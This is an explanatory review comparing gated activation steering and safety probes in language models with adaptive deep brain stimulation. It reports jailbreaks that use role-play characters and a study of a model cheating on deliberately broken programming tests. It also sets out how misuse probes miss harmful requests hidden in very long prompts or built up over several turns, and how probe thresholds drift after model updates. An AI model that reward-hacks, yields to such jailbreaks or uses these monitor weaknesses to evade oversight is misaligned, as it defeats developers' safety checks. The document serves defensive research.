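Activation capping adjusts the strength of steering to the size of the problem. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chat models in character. Developers train these models to act as a helpful assistant, but users can lead them into other roles, in which they are more likely to give harmful answers. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when it acts as the usual assistant minus its average over the characters it fully played. A high position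 along this axis means the model is behaving like the usual assistant. In simulated conversations, the position stayed high when users asked for help with code but fell when they confided emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

Capping sets a minimum position τ:

h becomes h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Let v be the axis scaled to length 1, so that ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and let τ be 3. If the position is 2, the minimum of 2 − 3 and 0 is −1. The formula subtracts −1 times v, which is the same as adding v, so the position rises to 3. If the position is 4, the minimum of 4 − 3 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. Always-on steering at α = 1 would also raise 2 to 3, but it would raise 4 to 5 as well.

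The formula has no separate strength α. A position of 2.9 gets a push of only 0.1, so the push doesn't jump suddenly at the threshold, unlike in CAST. The closest clinical parallel is probably closed-loop spinal cord stimulation, which also corrects in proportion to an error, but it corrects in both directions, while capping acts only when the position is too low.

Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. Their best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B at every token.

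Capping probably takes effect more often than its name suggests. The threshold τ is the 25th percentile of positions in a large collection of responses, most of them role-play, and it lies near the average position of the Assistant's own responses. If the Assistant's positions spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below τ and get pushed up, mostly by small amounts. This estimate is based on where the threshold lies, and the measured rate in ordinary conversations could be quite different.

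The problem is worse in languages other than English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared the average default state of Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages with caps calibrated in English. Only the English state lay above the caps, and the states for languages with little text on the web tended to lie furthest below them. A cap set in English would therefore change the model's typical state when it answers an ordinary question in Swahili, which is close to always-on steering. The comparison uses averages over whole responses and eight layers, so it does not show what share of tokens would be affected. Many English tokens may also fall below a cap even though the English average is above it.

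### A gate that checks the answer

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, built a gate that opens when a model's answer disagrees with its own activations. They gave models a list of nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by distracting filler and a question about one of the nouns. Models often named the wrong action even though a probe could read the right one from their activations. The repair works as follows:

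1. The model processes the prompt and picks an answer.
2. A probe reads an answer from the activations at one layer.
3. If the two answers agree, nothing happens.
4. If they differ, the researchers push the activations from the typical pattern for the model's answer towards the typical pattern for the probe's answer, then run the remaining layers again.

The push is half as long as the activation vector, and the method never uses the correct answer. The main test used six pairs per list and 1,200 trials for each model. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 7 to 28).

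This average gain reflects both wrong answers that the method corrected and right answers that it made wrong. Depending on the model, 64% to 97% of the answers that had been right stayed right. In a separate re-implementation, the method corrected 25% to 59% of wrong answers in four Pythia models, compared with 7% to 14% for a push of the same length in a random direction. In four small models from other families, it corrected at most 19%.

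When gated steering spoils a right answer, the cause is always a mistake by the probe. When the researchers replaced the probe's reading with the true answer, the gate stayed closed whenever the model was already right, so no right answer was lost. With this perfect detector, steering corrected all the wrong answers in the best case but only 18% in one model, because a better detector can't help much where steering has little control over the answer.

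The gate opened on 8% and 12% of trials in the two most accurate models and on 52% to 79% in the other six. So a gate may still open most of the time if the state it detects is common.

### Toxic text

The results of many comparisons between gated and always-on steering depend on how strong the always-on steering is. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out that both the intended effect of steering and the damage to other abilities can vary sharply with the layer and the strength. A gate may look good simply because the always-on steering was too strong. A fairer comparison varies the strength α for both methods and compares the damage at settings that produce the same intended effect.

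Fereidouni and colleagues did this for toxic text. They gave each model 500 prompts that tend to elicit toxic language, sampled ten continuations of each, and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. They measured the damage by perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which is higher when the model predicts ordinary text worse, and by the probability the model gave to the correct option on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU figure by more than 3%.

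| Method | Toxic output, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic output, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The 0.48% figure is 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000, compared with 326 without steering and 176 with DSAS alone. The researchers chose the cut-off for the separability test using this same model and task, which could have made the result look better than it should. The effect was probably small, because the other cut-offs they tried gave between 0.40% and 0.70%. A more serious limitation is that the result did not recur in Qwen-3, where DSAS did slightly better with the likelihood test alone (1.86%) than with both tests.

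Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that DSAS outperforms CAST, but here the two perform similarly, and CAST does better on Qwen-3. The versions of CAST may differ. Fereidouni and colleagues describe it as a gate that reads the current state at each step, so it could open and close in the middle of an answer.

The table has no row for always-on steering, which Fereidouni and colleagues show only as curves across a range of strengths. At equal toxicity, CAST and DSAS both had lower perplexity than always-on steering in both models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also report that DSAS gives a better trade-off than the same steering methods without a gate.

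The advantage of gating is less clear on MMLU. In Qwen-3, all methods scored about equally well over most of the range of toxicity. On a second task, removing a concept such as "football" from the model's output, strong steering with CAST lowered MMLU scores more than always-on steering did. This is possibly because a gate that misses some relevant tokens needs a larger α for the same overall effect, so when it opens on a question that doesn't need steering, it steers the model more strongly than always-on steering would.

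Most Wikipedia sentences and exam questions have nothing to do with toxic language, so the gate only has to stay closed on them, while always-on steering affects the model on every one. This is a sensible test of gating, but an easy one. A harder test would be whether the gate stays closed on a history of racist propaganda or a novel with an abusive character.

### Cheating on programming tasks

Always-on steering did much better in a test where the unwanted behaviour arises during useful work. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by cheating. They gave Qwen3.5-27B 30 programming tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that only a cheating program could pass, and ran each task twice. They also used the original versions of the tasks to check the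 model's ability.

They found a direction that separates reasoning about cheating from reasoning that rejects it, and tested capping and always-on steering along it. Here, capping lowers any position above τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. The table pairs settings that had the same effect on cheating.

| Setting | Cheated | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
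| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Capping, τ = −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Always-on, strength −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Capping, τ = −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Always-on, strength −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |

Neither method is clearly better. Out of 60 runs, capping solved the original task in three more runs in the first pair and three fewer in the second. The best overall result came from always-on steering with a different vector, which the researchers had optimised directly to make honest statements more likely and cheating ones less likely. At one strength it eliminated cheating, with 92% honest attempts and 82% of the original tasks solved.

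Always-on steering also did well on 309 everyday-language prompts that invite similar cheating. With vectors optimised separately for each method, the strongest capping setting produced 18% cheating answers and 8% degenerate ones, such as broken text. One always-on setting produced 12% cheating answers and 6% degenerate ones.

A gate can only preserve ability that always-on steering would reduce. In the programming test, the model solved between 70% and 77% of the original tasks with always-on steering along the shared direction, and 75% without steering, so there was little for a gate to preserve. The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit from capping. Meek and colleagues also found that capping changes the activations less, which may make its effects easier to predict over long tasks. In these results, though, the smaller change did not visibly improve performance.

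Adjusting the steering vector can also reduce the harm that always-on steering does to a model's abilities. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering applied to queries, the vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens. In a text of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically receive 80% of the attention. Steering the queries shifts some of this attention to less useful tokens, and stronger steering shifts more. The researchers removed the parts of the steering vector that cause this shift. Without a gate, this reduced the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven and kept more than 95% of the steering effect. Gated steering should have to outperform an always-on vector corrected in this way, for the same reason that adaptive DBS should have to outperform well-tuned continuous DBS.

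Adapting the steering strength to the input can improve accuracy only slightly. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which steers a selected set of activations in Gemma 2 9B, average accuracy on reasoning and maths questions was 83.96% with adaptive strength and 83.04% with fixed strength.

### What capping achieved

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, here by giving it a harmful character to play. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without steering, the jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a cut of this size, roughly a quarter to a third would still work. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold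 by their results on these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

The benchmark scores may have stayed intact because the cap does nothing during ordinary work, such as solving a maths problem. But if τ lies near the Assistant's average, the cap may act on many tokens even then, and the scores could have held up because the pushes were small. Recording how often the cap acted during the benchmarks would distinguish these explanations.

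The study doesn't provide a matched comparison with always-on steering either. Lu and colleagues also made harmful answers less common by steering along the same axis without a gate, but they steered at a single middle layer, while capping used 8 or 16 later ones. Yoo and colleagues, who used a different jailbreak in nine languages, found that always-on steering towards the Assistant cut harmful assistance in Qwen 3 32B from 51% to 23%, a reduction of about 55%. Because the two results come from different prompts, we can't use them to rank the methods. They do show that harmful answers can drop substantially without a gate, so the case for capping depends on whether it preserves more of the model's abilities.

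### Random timing

Fereidouni, Meek, Ravulapalli and their colleagues did not test a gate that opens at random but as often as the real one, which would be the counterpart to the random bursts in the trial by Little and colleagues. Ravulapalli and colleagues randomised the steering direction but kept the timing, which shows that the direction matters. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* randomised which activations to steer, and accuracy fell to 79.08%, which shows that the choice of activations matters.

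The curves from Fereidouni and colleagues partly fill this gap because they include weak always-on steering. If gates helped only by lowering the average dose, turning down α should have worked about as well. But steering a few tokens hard is different from steering all of them gently. Researchers could directly test whether it matters which tokens are steered, just by rerunning the prompts with the gate's openings moved to random tokens.

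### From research to products

The sensing part of gated steering is already in use. Meek and colleagues note that companies have used probes on activations in production systems to detect misuse such as cybercrime. Detecting misuse does not require changing the model's activations in response.

The public can try capping in a research demo that Anthropic made with Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the insides of neural networks. Visitors can chat with a standard model and a capped one and watch their positions along the Assistant Axis. Anthropic develops the Claude models and employs three of the researchers behind the axis. Lu and colleagues describe putting interventions like capping into production as an open challenge.

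## How well the trigger signal tracks the state it stands for

An adaptive implant and a gated model both act on a signal that stands in for a state, such as slow movement or harmful intent. A signal can correlate with a state and still often trigger the intervention at the wrong time. Suppose a patient moves slowly for 20% of the day, and beta power exceeds the threshold for 80% of that time and 20% of the rest. High beta does indicate slowness, but the device raises the current for 16% of the day while the patient is slow and another 16% while they are not, so half of the extra stimulation comes at the wrong time.

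van Wijk, de Bie and Beudel (2022), in *A systematic review of local field potential physiomarkers in Parkinson’s disease*, set three criteria for a useful control signal. It must follow the symptoms closely enough, be detectable in every patient, and be technically able to set stimulation automatically. They conclude that beta power, the best-studied signal, probably needs to improve on all three.

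### Who has a usable beta signal

To use beta power, clinicians first look for a peak, a frequency at which the recorded rhythm stands out from the background. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 65% of patients in ADAPT-PD had a usable signal on both sides of the brain. A study of recordings made during surgery found one in only 47% of 91 patients. Rates in other studies range from 78% to 95%.

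Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) shows that the 65% refers to patients on medication, which tends to lower beta power. Off medication, 78% of the ADAPT-PD patients had a signal on both sides. The share with a signal on at least one side was 85% on medication and 92% off it. One side can be enough, because the dual-threshold mode can control stimulation on both sides from a single signal.

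The trial also accepted any peak between 8 and 30 cycles a second. Off medication, 31% of the peaks were in the alpha band, below the beta range, so a study that accepts only beta peaks will count fewer patients. Koeglsperger and colleagues suspect that such definitions partly explain the low figure from surgery. Timing probably matters too, because inserting an electrode disturbs the tissue, which can suppress beta for weeks.

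Whether a peak is found also depends on the detection method. Clinicians found a peak in 85% of ADAPT-PD patients on medication, but an automated program found one in 71%. Some of the trial's doctors had checked patients for a peak before enrolling them, which may have raised the rates. Of the ten patients who failed the signal check, six had electrical artefacts in their recordings and four had a peak that was too weak or outside the accepted range.

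### From patients to moments

A clear beta peak can be a poor guide to a patient's symptoms. Van Wijk and colleagues pooled studies that compared beta-based signals with slowness and stiffness, and found a correlation of about 0.42, which means the signal explains about 17% of the variation in these symptoms between patients. Koeglsperger and colleagues put the share at 17% to 20%.

Even this estimate may be too high. The review used absolute values, so a correlation in the unexpected direction counted in favour of the link, and some studies that found no significant link gave no figure to pool. Gerster, Waterstraat and colleagues (*Beyond beta rhythms*, 2025) analysed 119 patients from five datasets and found a correlation of 0.24 between low beta and overall motor symptoms, which explains about 6% of the variation. The overall score includes tremor, so this result is not directly comparable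 with the review's. They also calculate that a stable result needs more than 100 patients. The median earlier study had 13, which helps explain why 17 earlier correlations were significant and 22 were not. Some of the unexplained variation also comes from differences between raters in the clinical scores.

Beta is a particularly weak guide to tremor. According to van Wijk and colleagues, it usually doesn't correlate with tremor scores and may briefly drop during strong tremor, so a device that follows beta could lower the current just when the tremor is worst. However, Koeglsperger and colleagues report that patients with tremor did no worse than others in recent trials of adaptive DBS.

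Ordinary behaviour changes the signal as well. *Dopamine-dependent scaling of subthalamic gamma bursts with movement velocity* notes that the beta peak weakens significantly during movement, so a low reading may mean that the medication is working or just that the patient is moving. Stanslaski and colleagues describe a patient whose signal fell overnight, and the device lowered the current in response. A low signal during sleep doesn't show that the patient would move well if awake.

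Koeglsperger and colleagues respond that the low correlations come from comparisons between patients, while a device tracks changes within one patient. Suppose one patient's beta power varies between 2 and 4 units and another's between 6 and 8, and each patient moves slowly when near the top of their own range. Beta power would be a poor guide to which patient is worse off, but it would work well in a device with a separate threshold for each patient.

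Evidence that beta activity tracks slowness of movement from moment to moment is mixed. Van Wijk and colleagues describe a study in which movements triggered around the time of a beta burst were slower, with a clear relation between burst size and speed in 9 of 12 patients. In *Device-embedded accelerometry complements neural signals for tracking parkinsonian motor states*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 patients at home for more than 1,900 hours while wrist monitors scored slowness every two minutes. Before stimulation began, the correlation between total low-beta power and slowness averaged −0.08, and its direction varied between patients.

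Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting beta power into the rhythm itself, which rises above the background as a peak, and the background, which spreads across all frequencies. As patients slowed down, the rhythm grew stronger and the background weaker, so the two changes partly cancelled out in the total. The rhythm alone had an average correlation of 0.26 with slowness. This correlation weakened during continuous stimulation, which is a serious problem because an adaptive device has to read its signal while it stimulates.

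The signal may track symptoms more closely in commercial devices than −0.08 suggests, because Liu and colleagues used the same frequency bands for everyone, while the ADAPT-PD device reads a narrow band around each patient's own peak. The study's two-minute averages also can't show how well half-second bursts track symptoms. Still, given these results, the reply from Koeglsperger and colleagues can't be taken as evidence that the moment-to-moment relation is strong, though it is logically sound.

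### Gamma rhythms, depression and pain

A gamma rhythm may be a better signal for some patients. When a device delivers 130 pulses a second, brain activity can synchronize at half that rate, about 65 cycles a second. This rhythm, called entrained gamma, guided stimulation in the trial by Oehrn and colleagues. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* reports that entrained gamma rises with dopamine levels and correlates with clinical improvement. Its main advantage is that it remains readable when stimulation has suppressed beta.

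Entrained gamma in the cortex has some of the same weaknesses, however. *Cortico-basal oscillations index naturalistic movements during deep brain stimulation* finds that it rises during movement, and notes that medication and the sleep–wake cycle also affect it. Because stimulation produces this rhythm, a device that switched its current off completely would lose its control signal.

Depression and pain have no agreed biomarker. Van Wijk and colleagues cite studies that link the slower alpha and theta rhythms to depressive symptoms in people with Parkinson's disease, but Koeglsperger and colleagues regard adaptive control of mood and other non-motor symptoms as exploratory. Closed-loop spinal cord stimulation doesn't need a pain biomarker because it doesn't use pain as an input.

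### What a probe reads

Probes on models have the same validity problem, because training favours whatever difference best separates the two sets of examples. If the harmful examples are mostly about hacking and the harmless ones about cooking, a probe that detects only the topic will score almost perfectly. Differences in writing style could also mislead it. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, warn that a detector trained on a hate-speech dataset will also flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures.

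The gap between telling patients apart and telling moments apart probably has a counterpart in AI models too. The DSAS gate learns from averages over whole texts but has to classify single tokens. A probe could separate toxic texts from neutral ones nearly perfectly and still fail to identify the sentence where a text turns toxic. To learn whether it can, researchers would have to test it on texts marked to show where the toxic passages begin and end.

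Long text can also make a probe fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on shorter prompts, then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens that contained a harmful request among large amounts of ordinary code. They also tested conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns.

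| Detector | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
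| Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. A 50-token request makes up less than 0.006% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly changes the average. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but it still missed most of the long attacks.

Using the highest scores instead of an average solves this problem but causes false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one such score. In the study, the attention probe missed no attacks in long prompts after this change, but it flagged 44% of the long harmless ones.

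As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues averaged the scores within windows of ten tokens and used the highest average. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

Neither remedy handled multi-turn attacks well. The window probe missed 26% of them, although its training data included such conversations. This may be because the malicious intent builds up over several turns, so no short window contains enough of it. The probe that used the highest scores missed few of these attacks but also flagged 70% of the harmless conversations about security.

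Another remedy is to use the probe alone for clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than using either detector alone, though the uncertainty was wide. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. A gate that checks the prompt once could also pass uncertain cases to a second detector, but this would be much harder for a gate that runs at every token. The study tested only prompt monitoring, so it doesn't show how well a probe would detect a change partway through an answer.

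### Combining signals

GAVEL addresses the topic problem with rules that combine several narrower signals. A small classifier reads the model's activations for 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, discussing taxes or asking someone to click a link. The rule for racist content applies only when the model is creating content, the subject is ethnic identity, and the model is either threatening someone or spreading hate. A request for a history lesson could meet the first two conditions but not the third.

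Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the rules on nine kinds of misuse and on harmless conversations about closely related subjects. Using the activations of the model Mistral-7B, a classifier trained on whole categories of misuse flagged 7% of the harmless conversations on average, and 35% of those related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless conversations, was 0.96 for GAVEL and 0.92 for the classifier. CAST flagged 60% of the harmless conversations, though it was designed to check a prompt and may not suit long dialogues.

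These results may overstate how well GAVEL works, because the same language model, GPT-4.1, wrote both its training examples and the test conversations. On two existing collections of ordinary conversations, the false-alarm rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. In most of the experiments, a rule's elements could come from anywhere in the conversation. Unrelated passages in a very long conversation might therefore satisfy a rule together, much as a long prompt gives a probe more chances to produce one high score.

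Requiring several signals also makes it easier to miss a real case. If a rule requires three elements and the classifier detects each of them 95% of the time, independently, the rule will catch only about 86% of violations. Rozenfeld and colleagues list steering as a possible response to a broken rule, but they tested only detection, so they haven't shown that such rules make good gates.

Clinical researchers have made similar proposals. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest using beta activity to decide whether to stimulate, gamma activity to set the strength, and a separate signal for tremor. Gerster and colleagues combined low beta, low gamma and the level of background activity, which raised the correlation with symptoms from 0.24 to 0.47. The explained variation rose from about 6% to 22%, but the comparison is still between patients.

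Liu and colleagues combined brain signals with a motion sensor built into the implant. The sensor alone predicted slowness better than the brain signals did, and it lost little accuracy during stimulation. Part of this advantage arises because the wrist monitors that supplied the slowness scores also measure movement. Even together, the sensor and brain signals explained only about 29% of the variation in slowness without stimulation and 25% with it.

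Most of these clinical methods combine signals to estimate one state better, whereas GAVEL's rules define the state more narrowly. Combining signals helps only if they carry different information, and van Wijk and colleagues note that some of the brain signals largely duplicate one another. Probes at neighbouring layers of a model may well duplicate one another too, since each layer passes most of its input on to the next.

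### Predicting a state and causing it

A signal can predict a state without causing it, and the evidence that beta is a cause is mixed. Some studies found that stimulating the brain at about 20 pulses a second, within the beta range, slows movement, which suggests that the rhythm contributes to slowness. But Eusebio, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of low-frequency stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus on movement*, noted that such experiments had varied in method and result. Van Wijk and colleagues add that in animal models of progressive Parkinson's disease, symptoms can appear before the beta peak. Beta peaks also occur in people with dystonia, a different movement disorder.

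Van Wijk and colleagues argue that a control signal may not need to cause the symptoms, provided that it correlates strongly enough with them and keeps doing so over time. This is convincing when the signal is used only to start stimulation, but less so when it is also used to decide when to stop. In that case, stimulation has to change the signal and the symptom together, or the device may reduce the current while the patient is still moving slowly.

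Beta power and slowness often fall together during DBS. Eusebio, Cagnan and Brown (2012), in *Does suppression of oscillatory synchronisation mediate some of the therapeutic effects*, consider whether suppressing the rhythm produces part of the benefit. The joint fall doesn't settle this, because stimulation might reduce each by a separate route. Liu and colleagues found a weaker link between the two during stimulation, which suggests that suppressing beta and treating slowness can each happen without the other.

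In a model, steering can suppress the signal by arithmetic alone. A linear probe computes a score from the activations h, using its learned weights w and a constant b:

score = ⟨w, h⟩ + b

If steering adds αv to h before the probe reads it, the score changes by α⟨w, v⟩. With ⟨w, v⟩ = 2 and α = −3, it falls by 6 regardless of the text, even if the model goes on to write the same harmful answer. A gate that reads activations after steering could therefore close too early. The risk is greatest when developers use the same direction to detect a state and to steer against it. A gate that reads only the unsteered prompt avoids this problem, but it can't detect whether steering has worked, so developers have to examine the model's output to find out. Accurate detection doesn't guarantee control either. In the test by Ravulapalli and colleagues, steering corrected few of one model's errors even with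 a perfect detector.

The share of patients without a beta peak doesn't predict how often a gate in a model will lack a usable signal. A probe may similarly fail to read a concept in one model and succeed in another, and Rozenfeld and colleagues found that smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier signals. But every user of a model shares the same weights, so a missing signal is a fault of the model or the probe rather than a trait of particular users. Developers can also search every layer and train on more examples, while a surgeon can't keep moving an electrode until a rhythm appears.

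## Threshold drift and false triggers

A signal can track a patient's state well and still control stimulation badly, because the device responds only when the signal is above a threshold. Suppose a patient's beta power is 300 units during periods of slow movement and 200 at other times, so a threshold of 250 separates the two. If every reading then rises by 100 units, the difference between the two stays the same, but even the lower reading is now 300, so the device raises the current all day.

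### How clinicians set thresholds

Stanslaski and colleagues report that clinicians in ADAPT-PD set the thresholds by testing how the signal responded to stimulation while the patient was off medication. For the dual-threshold mode, the upper threshold was the signal's 30-second average at the lowest acceptable current, and the lower threshold was its 30-second average at the highest acceptable current. For the single-threshold mode, the clinician measured the signal with no current and at the highest current, then placed the threshold three-quarters of the way between the two readings. The signal also had to stay past a threshold for a minimum time, so that a brief spike would not change the current.

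Other methods base the thresholds on readings from the patient's ordinary days. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, clinicians usually recorded beta power at home for several days and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the daytime readings. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe setting the lower threshold 20% of the signal's range above its minimum and the upper threshold the same distance below its maximum, so readings between 100 and 200 would give thresholds of 120 and 180.

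These methods can give different thresholds for the same patient. A percentile also fixes only the share of time the signal spends above the threshold. With the 75th percentile, beta power counts as high for a quarter of the recorded daytime, whether the patient moved slowly for one hour a day or six.

### Why clinicians wait after surgery

Behnke, Peach and colleagues (2025) followed 33 patients for up to 44 months in *Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power*. Within days of surgery, beta power averaged 13% of its three-month level, and it did not change significantly after three months. A threshold set in the first week would therefore be far too low by the third month, and the device would keep the current near its upper limit.

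The signal's frequency also changes. Between the first recording and the third month, the largest beta peak shifted by more than 5 Hz or disappeared in 57% of brain hemispheres, compared with 27% between the third and twelfth months. The ADAPT-PD device measures a band only 5 Hz wide, so a shift that large can move the peak outside that band.

Koeglsperger and colleagues advise starting adaptive stimulation no earlier than a month after surgery, and later if beta power has not settled. Behnke and colleagues suggest waiting up to three months, but they took no recordings in between, so the signal may settle sooner. *Longitudinal Recordings Reveal Transient Increase of Alpha/Low-Beta Power in the Subthalamic Nucleus* describes an exception, a patient whose beta power was strongest a week after surgery and then declined.

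### Why thresholds need later review

Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend periodic review because beta power varies with medication, disease progression and stimulation. The evidence for disease progression is the weakest of the three. Behnke and colleagues found no lasting rise in beta power after the first months, and *Lack of progression of beta dynamics after long‐term subthalamic neurostimulation* reports stable beta power for up to five years. However, both studies recorded patients with medication and stimulation off. An implant at home reads the signal with both on, and doctors change both as the disease advances, so progression may still require new thresholds.

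Beta power shifts much more in home recordings. In *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease*, Falciglia, Caffi and colleagues (2025) analysed months of data from four patients. After every recalibration, beta power drifted past the new thresholds, which left patients at the minimum or maximum current for long periods. The researchers trained a model to forecast each patient's range of beta power up to six days ahead. It predicted the 10th and 90th percentiles with an average error below 10%, but it has not yet been used to set thresholds in a working implant.

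Switching from continuous to adaptive stimulation can change the signal. Caffi, Romito and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive vs. Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation*, recorded one patient for 11 months. The frequency of the beta peak hardly moved, but its median strength during waking hours was 220 nanovolts on adaptive stimulation and 95 on continuous, with medication unchanged. Sleep lowered it to 66 on adaptive stimulation but made no significant difference on continuous. The clinicians had first chosen the thresholds from a day of continuous stimulation, and the signal changed once the adaptive mode began.

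A gate that reads activations at every token could have the same problem if developers calibrate it only on unsteered text. This is an inference, and one patient can't show how large the effect would be in a model.

### Threshold problems in eight patients

In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, the current was stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of 16 hemispheres at the first adjustment visit. A stuck device is in effect open-loop, and it holds the current at a level the clinician had chosen as an extreme. In one patient, the current on the right side stayed at the upper limit for most of the day, so the clinicians raised the thresholds on that side from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500. In another patient, they had set the thresholds too high, based on a short recording in the clinic, and the current stayed at the lower limit while the patient still had symptoms.

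Trends over several days complicated the settings in three hemispheres. Clinicians also couldn't copy thresholds from one patient to another, because the final upper thresholds ranged from 225 to 3,160.

False triggers were harder to fix. Four of the eight patients had periods of involuntary movement even though the current was following the signal properly. Movement can create electrical artefacts that look like high beta power, so the device raises the current, which can cause more involuntary movement. In one patient, a test in the clinic confirmed that artefacts caused most of the rise in the signal during walking. The clinicians made three changes:

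- They used only the signal from the less affected side of the brain.
- They required the signal to stay high for 3.6 seconds before the current rose.
- They lowered the maximum current.

The first two changes make false triggers less likely, and the third limits the harm when one occurs. The lack of blinding matters less for these findings than for the patients' ratings, because most of the problems are visible in the device's recordings.

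### When a model changes but its probe does not

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether a probe's threshold still works after developers replace the model the probe was trained on. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then switched to another publicly released version of the model without changing the probes or thresholds.

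They compared the probe's false-positive rate, which is the share of benign prompts it flags, with its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three benign prompts score 1, 2 and 3, two harmful ones score 5 and 6, and the probe flags scores of 4 or more. If an update adds 2 to every score, the AUROC stays at 1 because the ranking is unchanged, but the probe now flags two of the three benign prompts.

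Real updates had much the same effect. In the largest shift, when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the original, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and never changed by more than that in the 18 main test cases.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of these 18 cases. In another, it fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%. Eight of the ten increases were among nine cases that mostly replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The other nine cases were mostly updates between instruction-tuned models, which are closer to a routine chatbot update, and only three of them shifted this much. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

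Shire and Kim propose storing a set of trusted benign prompts and scoring them again after each update. Their check uses the mean and spread of the new scores to estimate the false-positive rate, and raises an alarm if the rate has at least doubled or halved. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, it caught 92% of the changes that large and correctly passed 90% of the other cases. A check based on AUROC caught 2% of those changes. Counting the stored prompts that crossed the old threshold worked about as well as the proposed check.

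Choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within about 2% of its target in the nine cases tested. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, however. In the Mistral example, the probe detected 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

The stored prompts must also be free of harmful ones. When the researchers hid ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000, those ten used up the whole 1% allowance. The new threshold was so high that the probe flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

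### How many triggers are correct

Even a perfectly calibrated threshold can produce mostly false triggers if the target state is rare. The share of triggers that are correct, called precision, follows from three numbers, as in the formula used by *PreAct-Bench* (2026):

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (how common the state is), d is the share of real cases detected, and f is the false-positive rate. The table applies the formula to 100,000 conversations with d = 99%.

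| Base rate | False-positive rate | Correct triggers | False triggers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 99 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 99 | 14,985 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 5 | 1% | 19,800 | 800 | 96% |

Rare misuse of a chatbot resembles the first three rows. A patient who moves slowly for a fifth of the day resembles the last row, although beta power is far less accurate than the detector in the table. Epilepsy implants are closer to the rare case, because they may stimulate many times a day in someone who has few seizures.
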